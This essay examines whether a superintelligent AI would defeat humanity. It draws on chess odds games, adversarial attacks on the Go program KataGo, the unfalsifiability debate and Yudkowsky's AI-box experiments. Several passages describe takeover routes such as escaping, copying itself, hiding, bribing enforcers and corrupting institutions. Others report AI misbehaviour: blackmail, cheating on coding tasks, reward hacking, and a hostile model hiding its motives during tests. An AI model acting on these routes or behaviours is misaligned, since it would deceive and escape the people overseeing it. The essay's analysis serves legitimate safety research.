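| One knight | Lost every time, in a few games |

The queen games were easy. He avoided blunders and traded pieces whenever he could. By the usual count, a queen is worth nine points, a rook five, a bishop or knight three and a pawn one, so he began with 39 points to Stockfish's 30. If both sides traded all their bishops and knights, he would lead 27 to 18. His lead would grow from 30% to 50%, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with.

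The extra rook helped much less. A rook usually sits in its corner until late in the game, so at first he was effectively playing Stockfish on equal terms. By the time his rook could do anything, he had usually lost most of his lead.

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity to an amateur facing a grandmaster, and said that the details of the fight don't matter because nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal points out that the same reasoning would make Stockfish the certain winner even without its queen. However wide the gap in skill, some handicap is big enough to cancel it.

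But an extra queen only helps a player who knows how to use it. As a child, titotal often lost to his father despite having an extra queen. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight makes up for about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master (the title below grandmaster), about 600 when that player is rated 1800, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. Humanity's factories and armies would likewise help only as much as people knew how to use them, and nobody knows whether people facing a superintelligence would be more like the adult titotal or the eight-year-old.

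### Leela's record at odds

Commenters on titotal's post objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent to use, because it chooses the move that works best against excellent replies, even when it is playing a beginner. One commenter compared it to an AI that never sends its nanotechnology order to the laboratory because it assumes the staff are also superintelligent and will see what the order is for. Another suggested rerunning the experiment with a chess program retrained on unequal positions.

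The developers of Leela Chess Zero, a free program built around a neural network, have since done roughly that. They first tried an ordinary network with adjusted settings. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara, given an extra knight, won six games against it, lost two and drew two. They then trained a network specifically for odds games. Marcogio9 (2024) reported in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that it won 14 of 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and lost two. In December 2024 the new network played Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's. Liang also had an extra knight, but he won one game, lost six and drew seven, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025).

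Humans do much better when they have time to think. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a former US champion who advised IBM on Deep Blue, played eight slow games with an extra knight, while Leela took only a second or two over each move. He won two, lost one and drew five. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), a forum thread about the match, also reports that Fabiano Caruana, then the world number two, lost 8.5–0.5 the next day with the same extra knight in *blitz* games, where each player has only a few minutes. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, another of the world's best players, lost a blitz match 14–2 at knight odds and then one 9.5–4.5 at rook odds. Nakamura had expected the extra rook to make more of a difference.

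In November 2025 a group of strong Israeli players gave Leela a stricter test, with 90 minutes each, prize money and organisers who could rule out cheating. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela, playing without a rook, won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166. In every game Leela lost, its opponent had an accuracy score of at least 97%, on a scale that compares a player's moves with Stockfish's choices.

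Kaufman, who runs the odds-playing versions of Leela on his home computers, then offered $300 to the first strong titled player to outscore Leela at blitz when it started without its queen and the human started without only a knight. Grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong outscored Leela, by 20 points to 14, and he lost more games than he won on his first day.

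These results make titotal's nine wins look much less impressive. His blitz rating on the chess site Lichess was about 1200. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, Kaufman describes a survey of queen-odds games that put the break-even rating on the same scale at 2767 when Leela played White. By the Elo formula, titotal would score about one point in 8,000 games against Leela. The formula is unreliable for gaps this large, and a slower game would help him a lot, but he would still be very unlikely to win nine out of ten.

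### Why a program trained for odds games does better

Leela's advantage in odds games has little to do with strength at ordinary chess. *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports that Stockfish beat Leela in the engine championship final by 35 wins to 18, with 47 draws. Stockfish also won a more recent final, against Reckless, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

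The difference is in how the program models its opponent. Suppose a program without its queen has two possible moves, and ignore draws. The first leads to a long, simple game that a human opponent will win 95% of the time. The second sets a trap. A perfect opponent would see it and win sooner, but a human will miss it 30% of the time and then lose half of those games. The trap therefore gives the program a 15% chance of winning, compared with 5% for the first move. A program that models its opponent as perfect evaluates both positions as lost, so it picks the first move because that loss takes longer.

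The developers have adapted Leela in three ways to account for its opponent's likely mistakes. The simplest is a setting called *contempt*, which makes the program play as if its opponent were weaker and avoid exchanging pieces. This wasn't enough for the larger handicaps. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), ordinary networks played much worse as more pieces were removed, and sometimes evaluated positions as if their missing bishops were still on the board.

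The developers therefore retrained the networks on odds games, in which one side always plays with a piece missing and a network that imitates human play controls the other. Kaufman says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network needed 100,000 to 500,000 games. The retrained network learns strong play for one colour and human play for the other, so it can look for moves that people tend to miss.

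The third change is to how Leela searches the tree of possible continuations. On the opponent's turns, an ordinary search focuses more and more on the replies that turn out best, so the opponent it plans for gets stronger the longer it searches. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes a search that avoids this. After it has visited a position on the opponent's turn a set number of times, it freezes the mixture of good and bad replies it has tried and keeps drawing from that mixture. Leela can then examine its own moves more deeply while still allowing for human errors. Joshi tested both searches at queen odds against the same opponent.

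| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary search, more computing power eventually made Leela worse at odds chess, because it started playing like a normal chess program again. Joshi compared two versions of Leela, so the table doesn't measure how much better Leela is than Stockfish.

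Some of the improvement doesn't depend on exploiting human weaknesses. When a forum member suggested that the tricks would work less well against other programs, Kaufman replied that a player with less material should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, since trailing 9 to 8 is better than trailing 5 to 4. He found the odds versions "way better than any normal engine" against programs trained on human games.

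### What the odds games imply about a takeover

People who expect a superintelligence to win can fairly say that titotal's experiment underestimated the stronger side. Stockfish and human intuition were both poor guides to how well a mind that understood its opponents' mistakes could fight from a weak position. Leela Chess Zero's developers doubt that anyone imagined, when the project began two years earlier, that the program would beat grandmasters by wide margins without a rook. The essay about AlphaZero discussed below assumed that a grandmaster would crush a chess program that had no queen. In blitz, a human now needs to be close to international master strength to break even at those odds.

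The handicaps still matter, especially in slow games. Leela Chess Zero estimates that at 90 minutes each, an extra rook gives an international master an even match, and an extra knight does the same for a strong grandmaster. It values a queen at about twice as much as a rook, so a good player with an extra queen and plenty of time should still win. Longer games were worth about 600 rating points to the humans compared with blitz. This also bears on the dispute about laboratory experiments, because an AI that has to wait months for results gives its opponents months to think.

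Leela also had practice that an AI planning a takeover couldn't get. It could lose hundreds of thousands of training games and keep playing, while an AI that failed in one real attempt might not get another. The AI could practise persuasion or hacking separately, but not the whole takeover.

The hardest question is what real-world advantage would correspond to a queen. titotal accepts that we can learn very little about this from his experiment. The advantage would have to be much greater than having 30% more people, since generals have often won battles when badly outnumbered. He thinks that secrets, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side. But if people caught a rogue AI early, it might face every army in the world while still depending on humans for its electricity, and he writes that intelligence would be of limited use against a missile heading for its server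 farm.

A commenter replied that the AI wouldn't let things get that far. If developers noticed the danger in the laboratory, they could switch the system off without an army. If the AI had already escaped, it would hide, make copies of itself and find allies, as a clever human would. The commenter thought an open war could happen only in a narrow range of cases between these two, and that stories about such wars often show the AI making mistakes a person would avoid. Another commenter agreed about what would happen after an escape but thought humans were in a strong position before it. Even most employees of an AI company can't copy its best model out of the building, so an AI trying to escape would start at a severe disadvantage.

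An AI in conflict with humans could gain resources as well as lose them, because data centres, factories and people can change sides. In this respect the conflict might be less like chess, where captured pieces leave the board, than like the Japanese game shogi, where players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. A losing AI can also do things that no chess program can, such as bribing the people who enforce the rules. The initial count of resources is therefore a less reliable guide to who will win than it is in chess, although the AI still needs some way to make its first capture.

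### Chaos and the room for skill

A commenter on titotal's post thought that chess leaves more room for skill than noughts and crosses, where even a superintelligence can only draw. In the commenter's view, the real world leaves so much more room than chess that humans are like four-year-olds playing their third game.

Even in a very complicated world, though, some tasks could be so hard that nobody can do them well. Chaotic systems are the best-known example. In a chaotic system, a small error in what somebody knows about the present grows exponentially. If the error starts at size e₀ and doubles every T days, its size after t days is:

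e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/T)

If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error has grown a thousandfold, the forecast lasts about 20 days. Each thousandfold increase in the precision of the measurements adds only another 20 days. More intelligence might improve the calculation, but it can't supply measurements that nobody has made. Real weather forecasts become useless after about 10 days, when the average weather for that place and date is a better guide.

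Some people argue that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do. Single nerve cells can behave chaotically, and if whole brains sometimes do too, some human behaviour would be impossible to predict far ahead. An AI would then find it harder to manipulate a particular person over a long period. However, nobody has shown how much chaos in nerve cells affects what people do, and human swindlers already succeed without predicting their victims' every thought.

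A more general reply is that an agent doesn't need to predict a system far ahead if it can keep correcting it. A good pinball player can't calculate where the ball will be in a minute, but keeps it in places where the next shot is easy. Chaos can even make a system easier to steer, because a tiny push at the right moment has a large effect later. In the example above, an agent that halves the error every two days keeps it constant. If the agent can act only every 20 days, the error grows about a thousandfold between corrections, and each correction has to cut it by the same factor.

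The reply works only while the agent can observe the system and make corrections. A commenter on the chaos argument added that other people can make corrections too, and that defenders who react faster could cancel an AI's small pushes even if they were much less intelligent.

Chaos is therefore a bigger problem for some takeover plans than for others. A plan that the AI can't adjust once it starts, such as releasing a pathogen after cutting itself off from the world, depends on the AI's initial predictions. An AI that advises a government every day for years can adjust as it goes. An AI could also choose plans that work however the unpredictable parts turn out, just as a farmer can store grain without knowing next year's weather.

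This still leaves the problem of having only one attempt. A slight advantage in judgement will probably show over 1,000 small decisions, but it may not show in a single contest where luck matters a lot. The comparison with Stockfish obscures this because chess involves no luck and anyone can play Stockfish again.

### Gaps in a strong player's game

A very strong player can also have surprising weaknesses. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a *fortress*, a blocked position in which White has extra pieces but no way to break through. A beginner can see that Black only has to keep moving the king back and forth to draw, but Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White. It relies heavily on searching through moves, and corrects its evaluation only when the search gets close enough to the 50-move rule, which makes a game a draw after 50 moves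 by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

These positions come up in real games too. *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* describes a fortress in the championship final that Stockfish evaluated as a win for a while, though Stockfish still won the final easily. One commenter on the fortress essay explained that programmers know how to detect such positions, but Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it makes the program stronger in test games, and fortresses are too rare to be worth the extra complexity. The essay concludes that an AI could similarly be worse than people at some tasks and still defeat them.

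Stockfish wins despite this weakness because its opponents rarely reach such a position before they lose. But KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, had a weakness that opponents could exploit almost every time.

In 2022 Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, an *adversary*, only to beat KataGo. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could consult KataGo's network when choosing its moves. The first adversary won more than 99% of its games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and more than half when KataGo searched enough to play at a nearly superhuman level. Many Go players weren't impressed, because it won by getting KataGo to end the game too early under a scoring rule that people rarely use.

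The improved adversary in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), by the same researchers, was harder to dismiss. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It let KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then surrounded KataGo's encircling stones. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save them. The adversary was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without computer help during play.

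KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others: training repeatedly against new adversaries, and using a different kind of neural network. The defences helped against the original attack, but newly trained adversaries still won most of their games against each one. They beat the version that KataGo's developers had patched 91% of the time, usually with a variation of the same ring trick.

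The Go program KataGo is the best evidence that a player can be far stronger than people in ordinary games and still lose reliably to a weak opponent. A superintelligence might have a similar weakness, but people would have to find it. The researchers who found KataGo's could train against a copy that never learned from its losses, and they could lose as often as they liked. Developers might be able to test a new AI this way before releasing it. If the AI escaped, people would need a trick that worked the first time, against an opponent that could look for its own weaknesses.

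The same evidence counts against any plan to rely on friendly AI systems for defence. If a system as strong as KataGo is hard to protect against a much weaker attacker, a superintelligence might find gaps in the AI systems that guard power stations and laboratories.

### More than two players

In chess, adding players to one side helps less than it might seem, because the team still makes only one move at a time. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay about the chess program AlphaZero, imagines all the world's grandmasters choosing one move a day together. It predicts that AlphaZero would win 100 games before they won one. In the real world, millions of defenders can act at once. One team can trace stolen money while another checks data centres, and they don't all have to agree on a plan.

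Defenders can also change the situation before the AI makes its move. A critic of Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story thinks Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence arriving in a world much like today's. The critic expects earlier inventions to have changed the world by then, and nanotechnology to develop gradually and spread to many people, who would have time to prepare defences. The critic's example, in which people have already moved their minds into computers and so can't catch a virus, is at least as speculative as the nanomachines. But the broader point doesn't depend on that example, since banks and hospitals already improve their defences after each new kind of attack.

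People can adapt only to a danger they notice, and only if they have enough time. In Yudkowsky's story, they neither notice the danger nor have time to respond. A slower takeover gives people more time, but they might trust the AI throughout, as they do in *AI 2027*. Defenders with AI of their own would be in a much better position. titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI that cooperates with people might defeat a more intelligent rogue one, because it would have humanity's resources as well. This assumes that at least some capable AI systems would be loyal, which Buterin and Kokotajlo disagreed about.

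Having many players can help the AI too. Some people may take its side, and others may disagree about whether there is a threat. One commenter under titotal's post imagined a version of Stockfish whose processor slowed down as its pieces spread out. The commenter argued that human societies are a bit like this, because their ability to think together depends on governments, markets and news that an opponent could attack. The commenter's example was Operation Bernhard, in which Nazi Germany forged British banknotes during the Second World War. A determined opponent with no fear of retaliation might have forged enough to wreck the currency.

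Somebody else replied that the British government could have used tax and bank records to restore people's savings, and then printed new notes that were harder to forge. Governments can change the rules in an emergency, which a chess player can't do. This defence depends on reliable officials and records, so it would be much weaker against an AI that had already corrupted them.

### AlphaZero's familiar moves

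The AlphaZero essay also challenges the idea that a superintelligence's moves would be beyond human understanding. AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 only by playing against itself. It became far stronger than any person, but it rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. When researchers examined its network, they found quantities that matched many human concepts, such as which side has more material, along with many that nobody could interpret. Experts can usually explain why one of its moves was worth considering, even if they can't explain why it was best.

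*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* concludes that a superintelligence would mostly do what people already do, but better. If asked to design a fusion power plant, it would start from known approaches, run imperfect simulations and plan experiments. The essay predicts that such an AI would be more efficient than people, but would not perform "magic" that overturns known physics.

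If this is right, people could predict more about a takeover than the comparison with Stockfish suggests. They might not foresee the exact plan, but they could expect it to need energy, computers, money and human helpers, and could watch for an AI acquiring them. Naming mechanisms would then be more useful, but the AI would be no easier to beat, since grandmasters can understand most of AlphaZero's moves and would still lose to it.

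Commenters objected that Go looks different from chess. A perfect player of noughts and crosses makes moves that everyone already knows. The best chess programs mostly play in ways that people recognise, but the best Go programs depart further from human play, in a game with far more possible positions. If the trend continues, a superintelligence's actions in the real world would look even stranger. However, three games are weak evidence of a trend, and Go's rules don't include the physical limits that the essay relies on. People have also studied chess for centuries under almost unchanged rules, so they may understand it unusually well. They have studied fusion plants for much less time, and have never had a real AI takeover to study.

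The essay estimates that AlphaZero, rated about 3500, would play roughly 2,000 points worse without its queen, at about 1500, so a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it easily. Nobody had played these games at the time. Leela's results suggest that the estimate is around 900 points too low for a program trained to play at odds, at least in blitz. The essay's qualitative claim, that a big enough disadvantage defeats any amount of skill, still holds.

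### Which premises the evidence touches

The evidence bears on some of the four premises (strength, conflicting aims, room for skill and starting position) much more than on others.

| Evidence | Premise it touches | Which way it points |
|---|---|---|
| titotal's games against Stockfish | Starting position | A large enough handicap can defeat a far stronger player |
| Leela's odds games | Starting position and strength | The handicap has to be larger than most people thought, especially when humans have little time |
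| Noughts and crosses, and chaotic systems | Room for skill | Extra intelligence helps less with simple tasks and with long plans that can't be corrected |
| Stockfish's fortresses | Strength | A player can win overall despite blind spots |
| The attacks on KataGo | Strength | A blind spot can be decisive if opponents have enough chances to find it |
| Many defenders who adapt | Starting position and strength | Helps humanity if people notice in time and have AI systems they can trust |
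| AlphaZero's familiar play | None directly | Some features of a plan may be predictable, whoever wins |

No result from chess or Go can show whether an AI would want to take anything from people, so this evidence neither supports nor weakens the premise about conflicting aims.

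## Whether a claim about the outcome alone can be tested

Anyone who doubts that Stockfish would beat an amateur can watch them play, and can watch a thousand more games if one might be a fluke. *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, an essay about what narrow game-playing programs suggest about more general AI, reports that AlphaZero lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish, 5 of 600 with White and 19 of 600 with Black. That is a loss rate of 2%, and with so many games the true rate was very probably between about 1% and 3%. A single game could hardly have distinguished a program that loses 2% of the time from one that loses 20%, since either would probably have avoided losing.

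These games would have refuted the claim that AlphaZero was invincible, even if the person making it had never tried to predict its moves. Leela's odds games later undermined, at least for fast games, the prediction that a grandmaster would easily beat a top program that started without its queen. A claim about the outcome alone can therefore be tested. In chess, though, people can replay the contest as often as they like and the loser survives to see the results, while a superintelligence's bid for control might happen only once.

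The claim that a misaligned superintelligence would take over is technically falsifiable, because somebody could build one and watch it fail. But the claim's supporters expect that experiment to end in disaster. Critics who call the claim unfalsifiable mostly object that its supporters don't say what we should expect to see before a superintelligence is built.

### The charge

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they open by noting that their critics say their work will destroy the world.

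Barnett and colleagues concede that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence, so they ask for predictions about existing systems instead. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods produce AIs with alien preferences. If so, AIs already trained this way should show signs of them. Millions of people use these systems every day, often in unfamiliar situations and with new tools. Barnett and colleagues think the theory "would most naturally predict" that people would catch some of the systems plotting to kill everyone. In November 2025 they wrote that this rarely, if ever, happened.

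Barnett and colleagues also identify arguments that seem to fit any observation. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it until it acted friendly, and many different goals could produce the same behavior. Barnett and colleagues reply that we could say this about anybody. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence of a plot we should assume they are being generous.

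In their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares cite unfriendly AI behaviour as support for their theory. They list six cases, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by another Claude model, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and say that a theory of "alien drives" predicts such behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of these behaviours are distinctly human, and point out that Hitler was a human being. They accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining every new development after the fact, including the arrival of language models that were easy to make friendly, and call this method closer to theology than to science.

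The complaint about friendliness is a good one, but the "human drives" theory is just as hard to test. People have blackmailed, cheated, flattered and murdered one another, so almost anything bad an AI does will resemble something a person has done. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K.'s line-by-line reply on LessWrong, offers a stranger example, the chatbot GPT-4o's obsession with spirals. This does seem less human, but it can't settle the matter, because neither side had said in advance what would count as an alien motive. S.K. also doubts that the distinction between human and alien drives offers much comfort, since the Nazis had human drives.

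The charge is mostly about what an AI would want, not whether it could win. Barnett and colleagues themselves predict an outcome without explaining how it would happen. They write that many generations of genetic engineering would eventually produce people who "could defeat all the unenhanced humans easily", and few readers are likely to ask them for the mechanism.

### Why would an AI try now?

S.K. makes the strongest published reply to the point about missing plots, arguing that no existing model can survive without humans or take over the world, so a model that wanted to do so would gain nothing by trying. S.K. adds that leading models can probably detect when researchers are testing them.

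This shows a weakness in the comparison with cookies. A coworker who wanted to poison the office could have done so on any working day for years, so every harmless day is evidence of good intentions. An AI that can't yet take over hasn't had that opportunity.

Good behaviour is weaker evidence of good motives the more likely a model with bad motives would be to behave the same way. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has dangerous motives. Researchers give it a test that flags 60% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones as plotting. If the test flags the model, the listener's estimate should rise to 75%, and if it doesn't, the estimate should fall to about 33%. But if dangerous models hide their motives so well that the test flags only 20% of them, the same share as of harmless ones, the estimate should stay at 50% whatever the result.

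A defender of the theory can't use the first version of the test when a model misbehaves and the second when it behaves well. Because Yudkowsky and Soares count the six cases in their favour, they must accept that a run of models without such cases would count against them, at least a little. One LessWrong commenter was fairly sure that the two would hold the same view if none of the six had happened, which would mean that their confidence comes from something other than these cases.

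One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to Barnett and colleagues, argued that many arguments about AI risk necessarily rely on logic, because there are good reasons to expect that the dangerous behaviour won't appear, or will be easy to correct, until systems are very capable. If so, the absence of that behaviour so far doesn't rebut the arguments. The commenter also complained that when researchers produce such behaviour in a laboratory, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial, although its purpose was only to show that the behaviour is possible.

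This is correct as a point about logic. An engineer can show that a bridge would collapse under a load that nobody has put on it. But engineers trust such calculations because they have tested steel and concrete. An argument about superintelligence also needs support for its premises, and some of these premises are about how training works, which researchers can study now.

### Predicting the end without the middle

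Yudkowsky has answered the charge of unfalsifiability by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. In a LessWrong debate, one participant cited a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 2^−60, or about one in 10^18. Other participants replied that an astronomer who predicts an asteroid impact can also predict where the asteroid will appear in the sky before then, and that scientists who forecast the climate of 2100 also forecast the climate of 2040.

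The atom example helps the critics more than it first appears to, because physicists know the atom's half-life from watching huge numbers of similar atoms, about half of which decayed in the first minute. When we trust a prediction about an outcome, we can usually test it either at an earlier stage or on similar cases. Supporters of the takeover claim ought to offer at least one such test.

One defender argued that people who worried about AI had predicted powerful general systems when most others thought such systems were impossible or very far away. On this argument, their predictions are hard to test only against those of critics who also expect powerful AI but no disaster, and those critics' predictions are equally hard to test. This is fair, but being right about how powerful AI would become isn't much evidence about what goals it would have.

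Some of the early predictions also couldn't have been proved wrong. Another participant went through MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, and found claims that an AI could earn money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The participant thought the claims had held up, but noted that a chatbot without charisma wouldn't have refuted the claim about charisma, because a later AI might still have it.

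A successful prediction also supports a theory only if rival theories didn't make the same prediction. Some people credit Yudkowsky and MIRI with foreseeing that AI systems would exploit flaws in the goals their developers set. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that researchers had seen this before MIRI existed. In a 1998 paper, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

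The two sides disagree about what will happen before the final outcome. Barnett and colleagues expect an intermediate period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not in others. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody can easily shut off but which can't easily take over the world either. They think people will notice problems during this period and fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare slow progress to raising dragons that grow up slowly, and say the adults will still "look at each other and nod and then roast you". If both sides wrote down what they expected from AI systems of intermediate power, later events could support one of them. Misbehaviour would be stronger evidence than good behaviour, though, because a patient hostile AI would also behave well, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*.

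### Mechanisms too dangerous to publish

*Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it harder for a speaker accused of vagueness to answer with a detailed mechanism.

The first is that the most convincing argument for an existential risk would be a detailed route to extinction, but working out the details increases the risk. Instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb would persuade far more people than a remark that a superintelligence might invent one, but they would also let somebody build it. Nielsen compares the task to your boss asking you to make the case for firing you. He sympathised with an AI investor who complained that "doomers" never describe convincingly how things would go wrong, but he thought this vagueness was something to "celebrate and preserve".

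The second paradox is that a strong enough argument may prevent the disaster it predicts. If someone in the early 1940s had convincingly shown that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build the bomb. Similarly, fear of climate change has helped drive investment in renewable energy. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, it can therefore be hard to tell whether the forecaster was wrong or the warning worked.

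Third, any route that people can describe in detail doesn't require superhuman intelligence. This is Vinge's problem of writing about a character cleverer than the author. The paradox matters less when a mechanism is offered as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. If a human can think of a workable plan, a superintelligence could presumably manage at least that one.

Nielsen thinks these obstacles exist whether the danger is real or "total baloney", and that they hinder arguments on both sides. The lack of a detailed scenario is normally a reasonable argument against a risk, as it would be for meteor strikes or natural pandemics. Here, people have good reasons not to supply the details, so the argument isn't especially compelling.

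The danger of publication is a good reason to leave the biology out of a pandemic story, but a weak reason to be vague about how an AI could gain influence through lobbying or how quickly robot factories could multiply. *AI 2027* discusses both without giving anyone a weapon. Even where secrecy is justified, listeners can't tell a speaker who is withholding a mechanism from one who doesn't have one. A few trusted experts could examine the details in private and publish only their verdict, but everyone else would have to rely on their judgment.

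In his April 2025 essay, Nielsen gives a more concrete scenario, in which a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. This doesn't change his earlier point. He lists the properties the cult wants without explaining how to produce them. He uses the scenario to show how sceptics and worriers typically answer each other, and says it is "not intended to convince anyone" to worry about existential risk.

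The essay shows that published evidence can support one step without supplying a recipe. Nielsen mentions that researchers accidentally engineered a form of mousepox that killed all the vaccinated mice it infected. This makes it harder to claim that nobody could combine lethality and vaccine resistance in one virus, but it doesn't show that anyone could do the same with a human disease.

Nielsen also describes a case in which an expert withheld a mechanism. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a bomb design so simple that he was unwilling to describe it. After McPhee published the remark, at least two people worked out plausible designs of their own. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built them, perhaps because the nuclear material is hard to get. Taylor's reputation made his claim believable without the details, but the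 claim alone encouraged people to look for a simple design.

### The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky made a similar choice in 2002. Some people thought developers could keep a superintelligence safe by sealing it in a computer and letting it communicate only by text. They were sure nothing it typed could persuade them to let it out. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a text chat lasting at least two hours. The other player, called the gatekeeper, only had to keep saying no, and Yudkowsky couldn't offer any real-world reward.

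The first two gatekeepers, Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, both let Yudkowsky out of the box. They confirmed this publicly, but the players had agreed not to reveal what was said. Yudkowsky explained that if he published a winning argument, people would say they would have responded differently. They would have taken the failure of one argument to persuade them as proof that the box was safe. Because he published only the result, they knew only that someone just as confident as they were had opened the box.

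Yudkowsky's secrecy about how he won protected the result from objections to the details, but it also made him less credible. Readers couldn't check whether a real AI could win the same way. For example, he might have told the gatekeepers that losing would draw public attention to the dangers of AI, an argument that would make sense only in a game. He has denied using any special trick, but how much we can learn about a real AI from the experiments depends on what he kept secret.

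Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. His three wins in five games are good evidence against the claim that nobody would ever open the box, but poor evidence of how often people would, because the players were few and came from a small group already interested in the subject. The results show what one human could do, so at best they set a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do.

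Anyone can check the moves of a chess game for cheating, but the public has only the players' word for what happened in the box experiments. Other people can still run the same kind of game. Researchers can also study persuasion more carefully by randomly assigning participants to talk to an AI or a human and comparing how many in each group change their minds.

### What people can test now

The claim that a superintelligence would win combines several smaller claims, and some of them are testable today.

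| What people can test | How they can test it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Skill against a handicap | Play many odds games | How large humanity's advantage would really be |
| Separate abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and laboratory help | Set tasks for current models, or run randomised trials | How much better a superintelligence would be |
| Behaviour when a model seems to have a chance to gain power | Stage such a chance and watch | Whether the model realised it was a test |
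| One step of a mechanism | Ask experts for probabilities, then compare them with later experiments | Whether another route would work |
| The final contest | No safe test exists | Who would win |

Expert estimates are the weakest of these until somebody checks them. Kokotajlo and titotal, for example, gave very different probabilities that a self-copying diamondoid factory is possible. When Nielsen asked on Twitter what would happen if somebody fired a single electron at the Earth with an enormous amount of energy, even people with relevant expertise in physics disagreed. Estimates with dates are more useful because everyone can see whether they fail, as Yudkowsky's prediction of nanotechnology by 2010 did.

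Even good results for every separate step wouldn't show how the steps would work together. Nobody has tested a full-scale nuclear war either, but people can estimate its effects because they know what one bomb does to a city. A takeover is harder to estimate this way because a superintelligence could change its plans when defenders respond, and researchers haven't been able to study even one superintelligence.

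Some people have tried betting instead. An ordinary bet on human extinction doesn't work, because nobody could collect the winnings. In the comments on Barnett and colleagues, two people discussed a version in which the sceptic pays immediately and the worrier repays a larger sum years later if the world is still in reasonable shape. The sceptic expected his investments to grow by 7.5% a year over nine years and saw a 25% chance that the other person wouldn't repay him for reasons unrelated to extinction, so he would need about 2.6 times his money back to break even. He put the chance of human extinction this century at much less than 1%, so the repayment he needed depended far more on his trust in the other person than on his estimate of the risk from AI.

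## How audiences respond, and attempts to combine the two framings

The more logically sound framing isn't necessarily the more persuasive one. Researchers could compare their persuasiveness fairly easily by describing a takeover mechanism to one randomly chosen group, telling another only that a far more capable opponent would win, and asking everyone before and after how likely a takeover is. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment between 2024 and 2026. Existing studies compare topics, whole arguments or styles of storytelling, so they provide only indirect evidence.

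### Tests of messages about AI risk

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* comes closest to testing how audiences respond to the two framings. AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven short arguments, then estimated the chance again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

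AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* summarises two arguments that differ roughly in whether they name a mechanism. The "second species" argument is that humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better, so an AI that did both better than humans would dominate them. It predicts an outcome without describing how it would happen. The "catastrophic tools" argument is that AI will speed up the invention of dangerous technologies and put them in more hands. This at least points towards a mechanism, and it raised people's estimates more.

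This is weak evidence. The catastrophic-tools argument names no particular weapon, and it covers people misusing AI as well as AI taking over. If the group divided its readers evenly among the arguments, each had only about 45 in the main round. At the average rates, nine of those readers would have raised their estimate and seven would have lowered it, so a handful of people could have changed the ranking.

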